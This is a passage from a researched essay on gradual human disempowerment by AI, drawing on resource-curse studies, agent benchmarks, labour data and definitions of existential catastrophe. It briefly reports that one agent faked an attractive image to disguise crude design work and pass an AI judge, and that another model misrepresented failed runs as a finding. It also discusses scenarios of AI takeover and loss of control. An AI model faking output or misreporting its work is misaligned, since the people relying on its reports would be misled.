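*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the more a country relied on oil exports, the more authoritarian its government tended to be. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities. Ross tested three explanations: oil money might let rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pay for stronger internal security forces, or bring growth without the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Each has a counterpart in the worry about AI, since a government might tax its people less, police them with machines and have less need for them to be educated.

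*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged this finding. Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, any of which might explain why they are less democratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 to compare, in effect, each country with its own past. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They judged that at most eight of the 53 countries that relied heavily on resources might have suffered from a resource curse.

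Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and began to receive the money themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant production became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often if only the larger producers count as oil states. Andersen and Ross also objected to how Haber and Menaldo had counted the 53 countries. Many of these became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same period.

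The reanalysis is persuasive because the effect appears when the theory predicts it should, once rulers control the money. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), describes the evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer as robust. This suggests that it matters whether governments or private companies collect the profits from AI. Most countries have no leading AI company, and their governments might collect very little, as the governments of oil-producing countries did before the 1970s. They would lose tax revenue from wages without gaining a new source of income, which is a different problem from the resource curse.

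The oil studies are also mainly about dictatorships that last, whereas the fear about AI in rich countries is that democracies will decay. The evidence on democracies is more reassuring. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and it has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. But about 70% of its government's revenue still comes from elsewhere, and Norwegians staff its ministries and army. No democracy has yet reached the point of needing its people for almost nothing, so we don't know what would happen if one did.

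Oil states also differ widely in how they treat people whose work they don't need. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from its resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and most people lived in extreme poverty. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is a poor description of Oman.

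Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Rulers who fear a revolt spend money on public services to prevent one. If they are right, Omanis got clinics and schools because the state feared them, even though it had little need of their labour. Their lives improved greatly, but they gained little say in government and no power to replace their ruler. Drago and Laine doubt that even these gains would last under AI, because a government with good surveillance and autonomous drones would have less reason to fear a revolt.

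### Have people been wrong about this before?

The strongest objection to the intelligence curse is that it underestimates democracies. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as pressure on wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his time and political power spread more widely. Markets created work that nobody could have foreseen, democracies built welfare states, and the United States broke up Standard Oil when it grew too powerful. Goldstein and Salib don't think this will happen automatically with AI, and they accept that institutions may need radical changes, for example to deal with AI voters that can copy themselves. But they expect markets and elections to keep producing solutions that no one can predict.

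The history supports Goldstein and Salib less than it seems to, because factories needed workers and armies needed soldiers throughout the period in which Marx's prediction failed. Goldstein and Salib would expect good institutions to produce rising wages and wider voting rights, but Kulveit and colleagues would expect the same from institutions that depended on people. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at people who were useful or had political rights, but not both.

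Being economically useful is not enough to give people influence. Plantation owners depended entirely on the work of enslaved people, who had almost no influence over how they lived. Most pensioners do no paid work and cost the state a great deal, yet politicians in rich democracies compete for their votes and are nervous about cutting pensions. This is evidence against the idea that people must be productive to have influence. If most adults lived on state payments, they would have an even larger share of the vote than pensioners do now.

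But pensioners live in a society that still runs on other people's work. If a government cancelled all pensions, the officials stopping the payments and the police facing the protests would have elderly parents. Workers would object too, since they expect to grow old. Pensioners can therefore rely on the implicit influence of everyone who still has a job. If agents did nearly all the work of government, recipients could still vote, but the government would have almost no human staff who could refuse to go along with ignoring them.

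This suggests that automating the police, the army and the civil service could threaten human influence more than automating ordinary jobs. Pensioners and Omanis both receive a lot from states that don't need their labour, but rulers in both cases have had to worry about how other people would react. A country that automated its offices and factories but kept people in its courts and security forces might preserve much of what protects pensioners today.

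Goldstein and Salib's case is stronger on cost. In the example economy, output tripled to $300. If wages then fell to zero, the government could pay every worker their old wage with $60, or 20% of output, and owners would still be several times richer than before. Sharing the gains would be easier than in Marx's day. Drago and Laine answer that countries compete, so one that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that invested the money in more AI. Competition would put less pressure on generous countries if AI made them rich enough to afford both a basic income and the investment in AI.

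In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring great abundance and freedom. At least for established democracies, his view fits the evidence better than Drago and Laine's view that the curse will happen by default. Dictatorships are different, since the oil studies suggest that rulers with an independent income tend to stay in power. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that governments tax AI now, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. An early tax would help pay for the transition, but a later government could keep the tax and stop sharing the money.

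## How much has been handed over so far, and how fast?

Whether governments still have time to act early depends on how much people have already handed over, and this differs for ability, use and authority. Ability is what agents can do in a test, use is how much people and firms employ them, and authority is what agents can decide without anyone's approval. The furniture maker could have an agent that is able to do all its timber buying, use it every day to compare prices, and still have a person choose and place every order. Ability and use would be high, but the agent would have no authority.

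By late 2026, researchers had good data on ability, rough data on use and very little on authority.

### What agents can do

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether agents could complete whole freelance projects. They bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, and ended up with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

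In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By the middle of 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November it was 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the AI company Anthropic's page about its new model. The next best model in Anthropic's comparison scored 21.3%.

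Some of this rise came from better equipment. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its work. Employers could do the same, so the improvement matters for outsourcing, but it isn't due only to better models. The index also leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people.

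The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which passed two to three times as many projects. For example, one agent's 3D bathroom design was crude, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the difference. Firms that rely on AI to check AI could also approve inadequate work, and so hand over tasks that their agents can't yet do.

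An agent that can do a job may still not be worth using. The Center capped spending on its best agent at $150 a project. If a firm spent that much on every attempt and 15.8% succeeded, each success would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. At a success rate of 41.3%, each success would cost about $360. The actual computing bill would be lower, because many attempts cost less than the cap and a firm would pick projects that suit agents, but checking which attempts had succeeded would add to the cost. When costs are this close, one new model can make outsourcing profitable.

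*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) suggests much steadier progress. The MIT researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of job tasks, choosing ones that involve text and on which AI could save at least a tenth of a worker's time. They had 41 AI models attempt examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings. An answer passed if a manager could use it without changes.

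Across all the models, 60% of answers passed, and 27% were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' pass rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Long tasks improved about as much as short ones, by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", in contrast to a "crashing wave", in which models suddenly go from nearly always failing at some kind of work to nearly always succeeding.

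The same data can make progress look slow or fast, depending on the measure. Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the length of task the best models can do at a given pass rate doubles every 2.7 months. Each doubling takes a gain of only about two percentage points in the pass rate, because doubling a task's length lowers the pass rate by about that much. They therefore prefer to measure speed by the pass rate.

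Their results are weaker evidence of what firms could hand over. Each task's instructions contained all the information a model needed, which real employers may have to collect from several departments. Models could not open files or ask questions, and had to answer in 700 words or fewer. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that a given success rate doesn't mean firms could or should automate the same share of tasks today. Reliability was also low for work that no one would check, since the best models reached an 80% pass rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

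### Steady progress, sudden handovers

An agent can improve steadily at small tasks but suddenly at whole projects. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the client rejects it if any of them is bad. The agent is equally likely to do each part well, and a mistake in one part doesn't make mistakes in the others more likely.

| Chance of doing each part well | Chance of an acceptable project |
|---|---|
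| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

If the agent improves by a steady ten points a year on each part of a project, it is almost useless for whole projects in the first two years, but two years later it completes more than a third of them.

This explains only some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index. To get from 2.5% to 41.3% in this example, the agent's success rate on each part would have to rise from about 69% to 92% in thirteen months, at least twice as fast as Mertens and colleagues measured. The better equipment probably accounts for some of the difference. Models may also have improved faster in 2026, after the MIT data end. The example also suggests that agents should do worse on longer projects, which tend to have more parts, but the Center for AI Safety found that they did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still couldn't do some jobs that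 are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. One model ran an experiment with such a tight limit on the length of replies that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a later round that included Claude Fable 5.2, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

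However, Epoch had already dropped one task, basic chart-making, from the test. An AI model could usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models become good enough. If so, an employer might see little change for years while models improve, and then hand over several tasks in quick succession.

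### How much people use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown.

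These figures are a poor guide to how much work people have outsourced. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email every morning counts as a daily user, and so does one who leaves a week of programming to a team of agents. The share of firms using AI could also stay the same for years while each firm handed over more of its work.

Programming can be studied more closely because programmers leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not keep up either. The likely reason is that making software also requires deciding what to build, testing it, and reviewing the changes, which He and colleagues (2026) studied at a firm that doubled its developers' output.

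Measuring the effect of AI by coding activity could therefore give a figure six times as large as counting finished products. Neither figure would show who made the decisions. If a person designs a program and agents write every line of it, the agents have done most of the work but decided only the details.

### Jobs and pay

Employment figures might show how much work has been handed over, since firms that hand work to agents should need fewer people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and they name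 AI as a possible cause.

This is weak evidence about AI agents. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The decline also began two and a half years before the first Remote Labor Index results, in which the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. Chatbots may already have let some firms manage with fewer staff when the decline began, but higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic could also explain much of the early fall.

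The lack of hiring fits Kulveit and colleagues' worry that firms will stop training people for work they expect agents to take over. In that case, jobs would disappear before agents could do them, and the employment figures would overstate how much work firms had handed over to agents.

More recent data look better for workers. Job openings in the US rose to 4.6% in October 2026, the highest rate since May 2024. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led the openings, even though both are vulnerable to AI. But the hiring rate held steady, so firms were advertising more jobs without filling them any faster. One month of data on openings also can't rule out a problem that may have built up over three years.

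Labour's share of income changes too slowly to help much in measuring how fast work is being handed to AI agents. In American businesses, it has fallen by an average of only about 0.15 percentage points a year since the early 1950s, even with the record low that Indeed Hiring Lab reported for early 2026. It falls for many reasons, including changes in trade and workers' bargaining power, so it would be hard to pick out the effect of a year or two of capable agents.

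Decisions can also pass to AI agents without changing employment or pay figures. If the furniture maker's directors keep their seats and salaries while an agent draws up the budget, nobody loses a job and labour's share of income stays the same.

### What people let AI decide

The best data on delegated decisions come from people's private lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also co-written the paper that named gradual disempowerment.

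They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. For example, a woman who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI assistant to write her comment opposing a plan to clear it, because she has no time to write one herself. If the comment doesn't express what she thinks, the assistant has disempowered her, even though she understands the plan and still cares about the forest.

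Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. Occasionally asking whether to send a message counts as mild, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life counts as severe. Claude models did the rating. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but that leaves a good deal of room for error on a four-level scale.

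Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Severe cases of people delegating their moral judgments or actions were rarer. About one conversation in 5,600 contained evidence that someone had actually acted against their own values. For instance, some users sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it because the words didn't sound like them.

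About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude what to say at every step of a romance and sent its messages almost word for word. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying.

Moderate and severe cases seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes from a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, so it may partly reflect a change in who did so. Sharma and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They also found that users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people may like having decisions made for them, and a company that trains its assistant on such ratings could end up encouraging this.

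Sharma and colleagues measured something quite different from gradual disempowerment. They looked only at consumer conversations and screened out purely technical ones, so an agent that buys all the timber for a furniture maker would not appear in their data. If it did, they might not count it as disempowerment, because they don't treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, and the agent may be doing exactly what the firm wants. They describe the loss in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and more structural than the one they measured. Low rates in their data are therefore little reassurance that people are keeping their influence over companies and governments.

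Before AI agents replace people, teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams leave value judgments to their assistants, important work could stop reflecting human values while humans are still officially doing it.

### Why nobody has measured the loss of influence

These figures suggest that AI's ability has grown much faster than its use, though none of them directly measures how fast work is being handed over. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the share of companies that see any effect of AI on profits did not grow. Companies could therefore hand over much more work in the next few years even if AI stopped improving now.

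They might also take much longer. Mertens and colleagues point out that connecting AI to a firm's own information can be difficult and expensive, especially for small firms. Epoch's experience suggests that an agent that meets most of an employer's standards still needs a person to check and correct its work. Some of the gap between what AI can do and how much it is used may exist because tests make work look easier to hand over than it is.

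Authority is harder to measure than work. Counting decisions doesn't help, because they vary so much in importance. Suppose the furniture maker's agents place 9,999 timber orders in a year and its directors make one decision, to keep the factory open. The directors' decision matters most to the town, even though the agents made 99.99% of the decisions.

The rate at which people overrule their agents is also hard to interpret. If managers reverse one in 100 of an agent's orders this year and one in 1,000 next year, the agent may have improved, or the managers may have stopped reading the orders. To tell which, someone would have to check a sample of old orders for mistakes the managers should have caught.

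Influence is even harder to measure because, in both countries and companies, nominal control looks the same as effective control until someone tests it. Even complete totals of the hours agents work and the dollars they spend would not show what would happen if people changed their minds about delegating to them.

A firm could test whether it can still take work back from its agents by running a department, such as timber purchasing, without them for a week and recording what goes wrong. If the remaining staff could still buy timber, but more slowly and at a higher price, the firm would know roughly how much time and money it would lose by taking the work back. If they could not buy it at all, the firm would learn that its control was nominal. No regular statistics cover such tests, so nobody can yet say whether people's ability to take work back is shrinking faster or more slowly than agents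 are taking it over.

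## When would a loss of influence be an existential catastrophe?

If the furniture maker tried to buy timber without its agents and failed, its directors would have lost control of its purchasing, but that would not be an existential catastrophe, a term for losses that ruin humanity's whole future. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the same loss as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". That could mean human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

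### The size and permanence of the loss

Both definitions imply that the loss must be drastic and permanent. People will probably never again be the world's best chess players, which is a permanent loss but a small one. Bostrom gives the example of a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade, which would be horrific, but humanity could recover from it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly reserves the term "strict" loss of control for AI outcomes that are both permanent and severe for humanity as a whole, and calls lesser cases "bounded".

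Permanence matters because the future could be very long. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) calculated that if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. If people lost all their influence for a century and then recovered it, the loss would cover one ten-millionth of that time. Several generations would suffer, but the loss would not be existential. If the loss were permanent, nearly all of it would fall on later generations, so people's comfort in the first few decades would be little reassurance.

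Relative disempowerment can pass both tests even if everyone lives well. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while the share that people direct falls from nearly all of it to 1%. People would direct about ten times as much as they do now but have no say over the other 99%. Kulveit and colleagues imagine most of it going to vast computing centres whose calculations serve no human purpose. They call this an enormous loss of potential because they compare it with what people could have done with those resources, not with how people live today, and that is the right comparison under Bostrom's definition. The size of the loss then depends on what the AI systems do with the 99%, and its permanence depends on whether people could ever reclaim it.

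Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Those peoples lost their influence largely through conquest, so the comparison shows what relative disempowerment might look like, but not how it would happen.

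Absolute disempowerment is worse for the people living through it, but it isn't necessarily permanent. AI systems might write the laws, run the courts and staff the police in every country. If the state forbade a woman to move house, she couldn't understand the rule, appeal against it or join a protest. This loss would be drastic, but it would not be existential if these governments fell after 30 years and people rebuilt their institutions. A comfortable loss of influence that nobody could reverse might do more damage to humanity's future.

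Nobody living through such a loss could be sure it was permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a totalitarian government that uses AI to take over the world. The government might still fall, so if an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, observers couldn't know whether they had seen one. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability.

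For example, suppose a handover of power to AI has a 60% chance of being permanent, and a permanent handover would make the future worth a tenth as much. The expected value of the future then falls by 54%, so the handover could count as an existential catastrophe on the day it happened, even if people later recovered. This definition is more useful for gradual disempowerment, because people would have to act before they could know whether the loss was permanent.

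### Influence now and the chance of keeping it

A low level of influence today doesn't by itself mean a high risk of losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) uses separate symbols for the two. H is how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Q is the probability that people will avoid a permanent loss of influence once a dangerous process has begun, either by keeping their influence or by regaining it. The probability of a permanent loss is therefore 1 − Q.

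Two imaginary worlds show why the difference matters. In the first, agents do most of the work of government, but people keep trained staff in reserve and hold regular votes on whether to take the work back. In the second, people still make most decisions, but they have stopped training anyone to run the power grid or the courts without AI.

| | Influence now (H) | Chance of avoiding permanent loss (Q) | Chance of permanent loss |
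|---|---|---|---|
| World with reserve staff | 0.3 | 90% | 10% |
| World without training | 0.8 | 40% | 60% |

The world without training is in much more danger than the world with reserve staff, even though its people have more influence today. Someone who counted only the decisions people still make would wrongly conclude that the world with reserve staff is the more endangered of the two.

The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Sienicki and Sienicki describe their scheme as conceptual and say that H has no calibrated scale. H also doesn't measure how influence is divided among people. If one dictator commanded every AI system, a human would be in charge, but almost everyone else would be powerless. Q is no easier to estimate, because a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent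 has to explain what would keep people from ever reversing it and whether they would have had time to act.

The scheme does expose a gap in risk estimates based only on disasters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that devastates civilisation, and a 20% chance that such a disaster would do permanent damage. The risk of existential catastrophe from disasters is then 2%. If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any disaster, the total risk is 5%, and an estimate based only on disasters would leave out more than half of it.

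### From lost influence to extinction

People could lose all their influence without going extinct. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simple route to extinction in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive. Competition for land would make this worse. Suppose a hectare of farmland earns its owner $300 a year in rent from a wheat farmer, while a data centre would pay $3,000 to cover it with solar panels. If enough owners choose the higher rent, food becomes expensive even as the economy grows.

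Supply chains could also fail through neglect. A city's waterworks needs chemicals and spare pumps. If the city's residents can pay very little, the pump manufacturer may make cooling equipment for data centres instead. Even residents with savings could lose their water supply if too few paying customers remained to keep the pump factory open.

Industry could also make the environment unlivable, as in Critch and Russell's production web story. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) contrasts the industries that machines need with those that serve only people, such as healthcare and farming. Without human customers, the industries that machines need would have little commercial reason to keep the air breathable or the rivers clean.

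Of these dangers, only an unlivable environment would clearly threaten everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places, and that some depend on infrastructure much less than others. High prices and broken supply chains would be deadliest in cities. A family growing its own food on land it securely owned might survive both, but it couldn't survive without breathable air. The argument that humans would go extinct therefore depends mainly on environmental damage, war, or machine industry taking even that family's land.

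In the post, Critch puts the chance that humanity dies out because of AI at about 85%. Losing control of one of the first AI systems with general abilities like a human's accounts for 35 percentage points of this, and gradually ceding control to AI after that accounts for the other 50. These figures imply that if humanity survives the arrival of those first systems, it has only about a 23% chance of surviving what follows. Critch expects the gradual case to happen mostly in the 2030s, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

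These figures are Critch's own judgment, and they rest on his expectation that between 1% and 10% of people will knowingly tolerate an economy that is driving humanity to extinction, and will gain power by doing so. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, some of whom said that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require anyone to accept extinction, so Critch's figures are weak evidence for it.

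### Would anyone pay to keep people alive?

A common objection is that a rich machine economy could keep everyone alive for a tiny share of its output. Suppose food, shelter and basic medicine cost $2,000 per person a year. For eight billion people that comes to $16 trillion, or about a seventh of world output today. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and these prices stayed the same, the share would fall to about a seventh of 1%.

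Countries could afford to keep their people alive even while competing with each other. A country that spent 1% of its output on this might therefore grow by 9.9% a year, while a rival that spent nothing on it grew by 10%. If their economies started at the same size, the rival's would be only about 5% larger after 50 years.

The cost of keeping everyone alive might not fall so far, because AI companies could drive up the price of land and energy. If necessities rose in price as fast as the economy grew, that cost would still be a seventh of output. Governments could prevent much of this, if they wanted to, by reserving farmland and energy for people.

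A low cost helps only if somebody is willing to pay it. Hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty today, although lifting them out of it would probably cost well under 1% of world output. The landowner who chose solar panels over wheat could also have afforded to leave the field to the farmer. Doing so would have cost the economy almost nothing, but the owner would have lost $2,700 a year.

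Still, very few people would need to be willing to pay for everyone's survival. A reader commenting on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, another copy of Critch's post, argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. If such people still controlled 1% of the enlarged economy, they could pay for everyone's survival seven times over at today's prices. Extinction through poverty would then be unlikely, unless their control had become nominal, in which case their wish to help would make no difference. They might not be able to buy protection from pollution or war, and the reader thought people might struggle to agree that they were heading for extinction.

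### Comfort without power

People who live on the generosity of a few owners, or of the AI systems themselves, could be safe and comfortable but have no influence. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider this a catastrophe if it were permanent, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own goals. Ord's description of an unrecoverable dystopia is harder to apply, since a world full of healthy, happy people doesn't obviously have "little or no value".

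In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), the law researcher Joshua Krook argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI would be an existential threat if people stopped running their own lives. Krook imagines AI systems that make better choices than people do about work, food and love. Anyone who insisted on choosing for themselves would end up worse off, so people would gradually stop choosing and lose the skill. Krook compares this to putting the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs.

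Krook argues that nothing could compensate people for this loss, and supports this mainly by discussing the "happy slave". Slaveholders in the American South used this figure to argue that food, shelter and contentment made up for the loss of freedom. Krook responds by citing Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

Douglass argues that slaveholders were wrong about how enslaved people felt. This gives us good reason to distrust anyone who claims that powerless people are content, including an AI system that reports on the people in its care. But it doesn't show that real contentment could never make up for a loss of autonomy. Slaveholders also forced people to work for the slaveholders' benefit, whereas Krook's AI acts for the benefit of the people it guides. Krook explicitly assumes that nothing could compensate for lost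 autonomy, and a reader who cares mainly about well-being has little reason to accept that assumption.

Krook's argument is also mostly about personal autonomy, which people can have without much collective influence. Someone in Luxembourg can choose a career, a partner and a religion, even though Luxembourg has little effect on the world's future. People in a machine-run world might have the same personal freedom. If so, Krook's objection would largely no longer apply, but humanity would still have no say in its future.

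Others might see the handover as a reasonable choice. People already let surgeons and pilots make decisions they would make badly themselves, and human governments have started terrible wars. If AI systems governed better and cared about people's welfare, people who insisted on staying in charge could be subjecting others to poverty or violence out of pride.

This argument is persuasive when people can end the delegation, as when a patient changes surgeons or a court ends a conservatorship. It is much weaker when they can't. Suppose AI government would make the future 10% better than human government, but there is some chance that the systems' values are subtly wrong and the future will be worth nothing. A permanent handover is then worth the risk only if that chance is below about 9%. People might also ruin the future themselves, which would make a larger risk acceptable. But if they could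 take power back when they noticed a problem, they could have most of the benefit with much less of the risk.

People also change their minds about what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control over its future as a collective ability to set goals and reset them. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world, and no country let women vote on equal terms with men. If people had permanently handed power to a machine that enforced the values of the time, it might still be enforcing them today. Permanent powerlessness could therefore be a catastrophe even for someone who doesn't value autonomy for its own sake.

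### AI as humanity's successor

Some people would welcome AI systems that replaced humanity altogether. Critch reports meeting people who think of AI as humanity's children and see human extinction as the normal passing of one generation. Others think a more advanced form of life would be worth the sacrifice. Critch strongly disagrees with these views, arguing that no one needs to be sacrificed because people can develop AI and also survive.

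Under the usual definitions, the replacement of humans by other beings isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, not the species Homo sapiens. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord speaks of "humanity or our rightful heirs" and says these heirs could be digital beings if they could fulfil humanity's potential. Greaves likewise thinks replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient, meaning they have experiences that can go well or badly for them. Even AI systems without experiences might be acceptable successors if they went on to create many beings who lived well.

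Much therefore depends on whether AI systems are sentient, which nobody knows. If they aren't, and never create anyone who is, the result could be what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", a rich and busy civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Companies that replace workers to save money have no reason to find out whether the systems they build are sentient. Ord hopes that any decision about what humanity becomes will be deliberate and careful, but in gradual disempowerment nobody makes that decision.

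## Does a faster transfer do more harm than a slower one of the same size?

A loss of influence is existential only if it is permanent, so the speed of the transfer to AI agents would matter a great deal if a faster transfer could make permanent a loss that would otherwise be temporary. Economists have studied this possibility for jobs and wages by asking what happens when two countries hand the same share of their work to machines, one several times faster than the other.

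Some economic models suggest that a country that automates faster can do lasting harm to its workers, even if it ends up with no more automation than a slower one. Economists disagree about whether avoiding this harm is worth waiting longer for the benefits.

### The retraining queue

People who lose a job to an AI agent often need training before they can do another, and a country has a limited number of teachers and training places. Training can keep up if people lose their jobs gradually, but if too many lose them at once, some wait years for a place and others give up on work. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, models this problem mathematically.

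In the model, AI eventually takes over a fixed share of all work, which Levy Yeyati calls ī. The fraction of ī that it has taken over so far is a, which climbs from nearly 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve:

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

Here t is time in years and κ is the speed of adoption. Each task employs one person, so the share of people who lose their jobs each year is:

Φ = īκa(1 − a)

The rate of job losses peaks at īκ/4, when adoption is half complete. Doubling the adoption speed κ doubles this peak, but the total number of people who lose their jobs stays the same. Adoption takes about 4.4/κ years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level.

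Suppose AI eventually takes over 40% of the work in each of two countries (ī = 0.4). Suppose also that each country can retrain at most 3% of its workforce a year, and that nobody waiting for retraining gives up.

| | Slow country (κ = 0.2) | Fast country (κ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | 22 years | 5.5 years |
| Total who lose their jobs | 40% | 40% |
| Job losses in the peak year | 2% | 8% |
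| Longest queue for retraining | None | 15.5% of the workforce |
| Longest wait | None | About 5 years |

The slow country always has more training places than it needs. In the fast country, for more than five years, people lose their jobs faster than the country can retrain them, and at the worst point over a seventh of the workforce is waiting for retraining.

Many of these people would not wait that long. Levy Yeyati's model allows them to give up, and tracks what happens to them with three equations:

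dU/dt = Φ − (ρ + μ)U

dL/dt = ρU

dD/dt = μU

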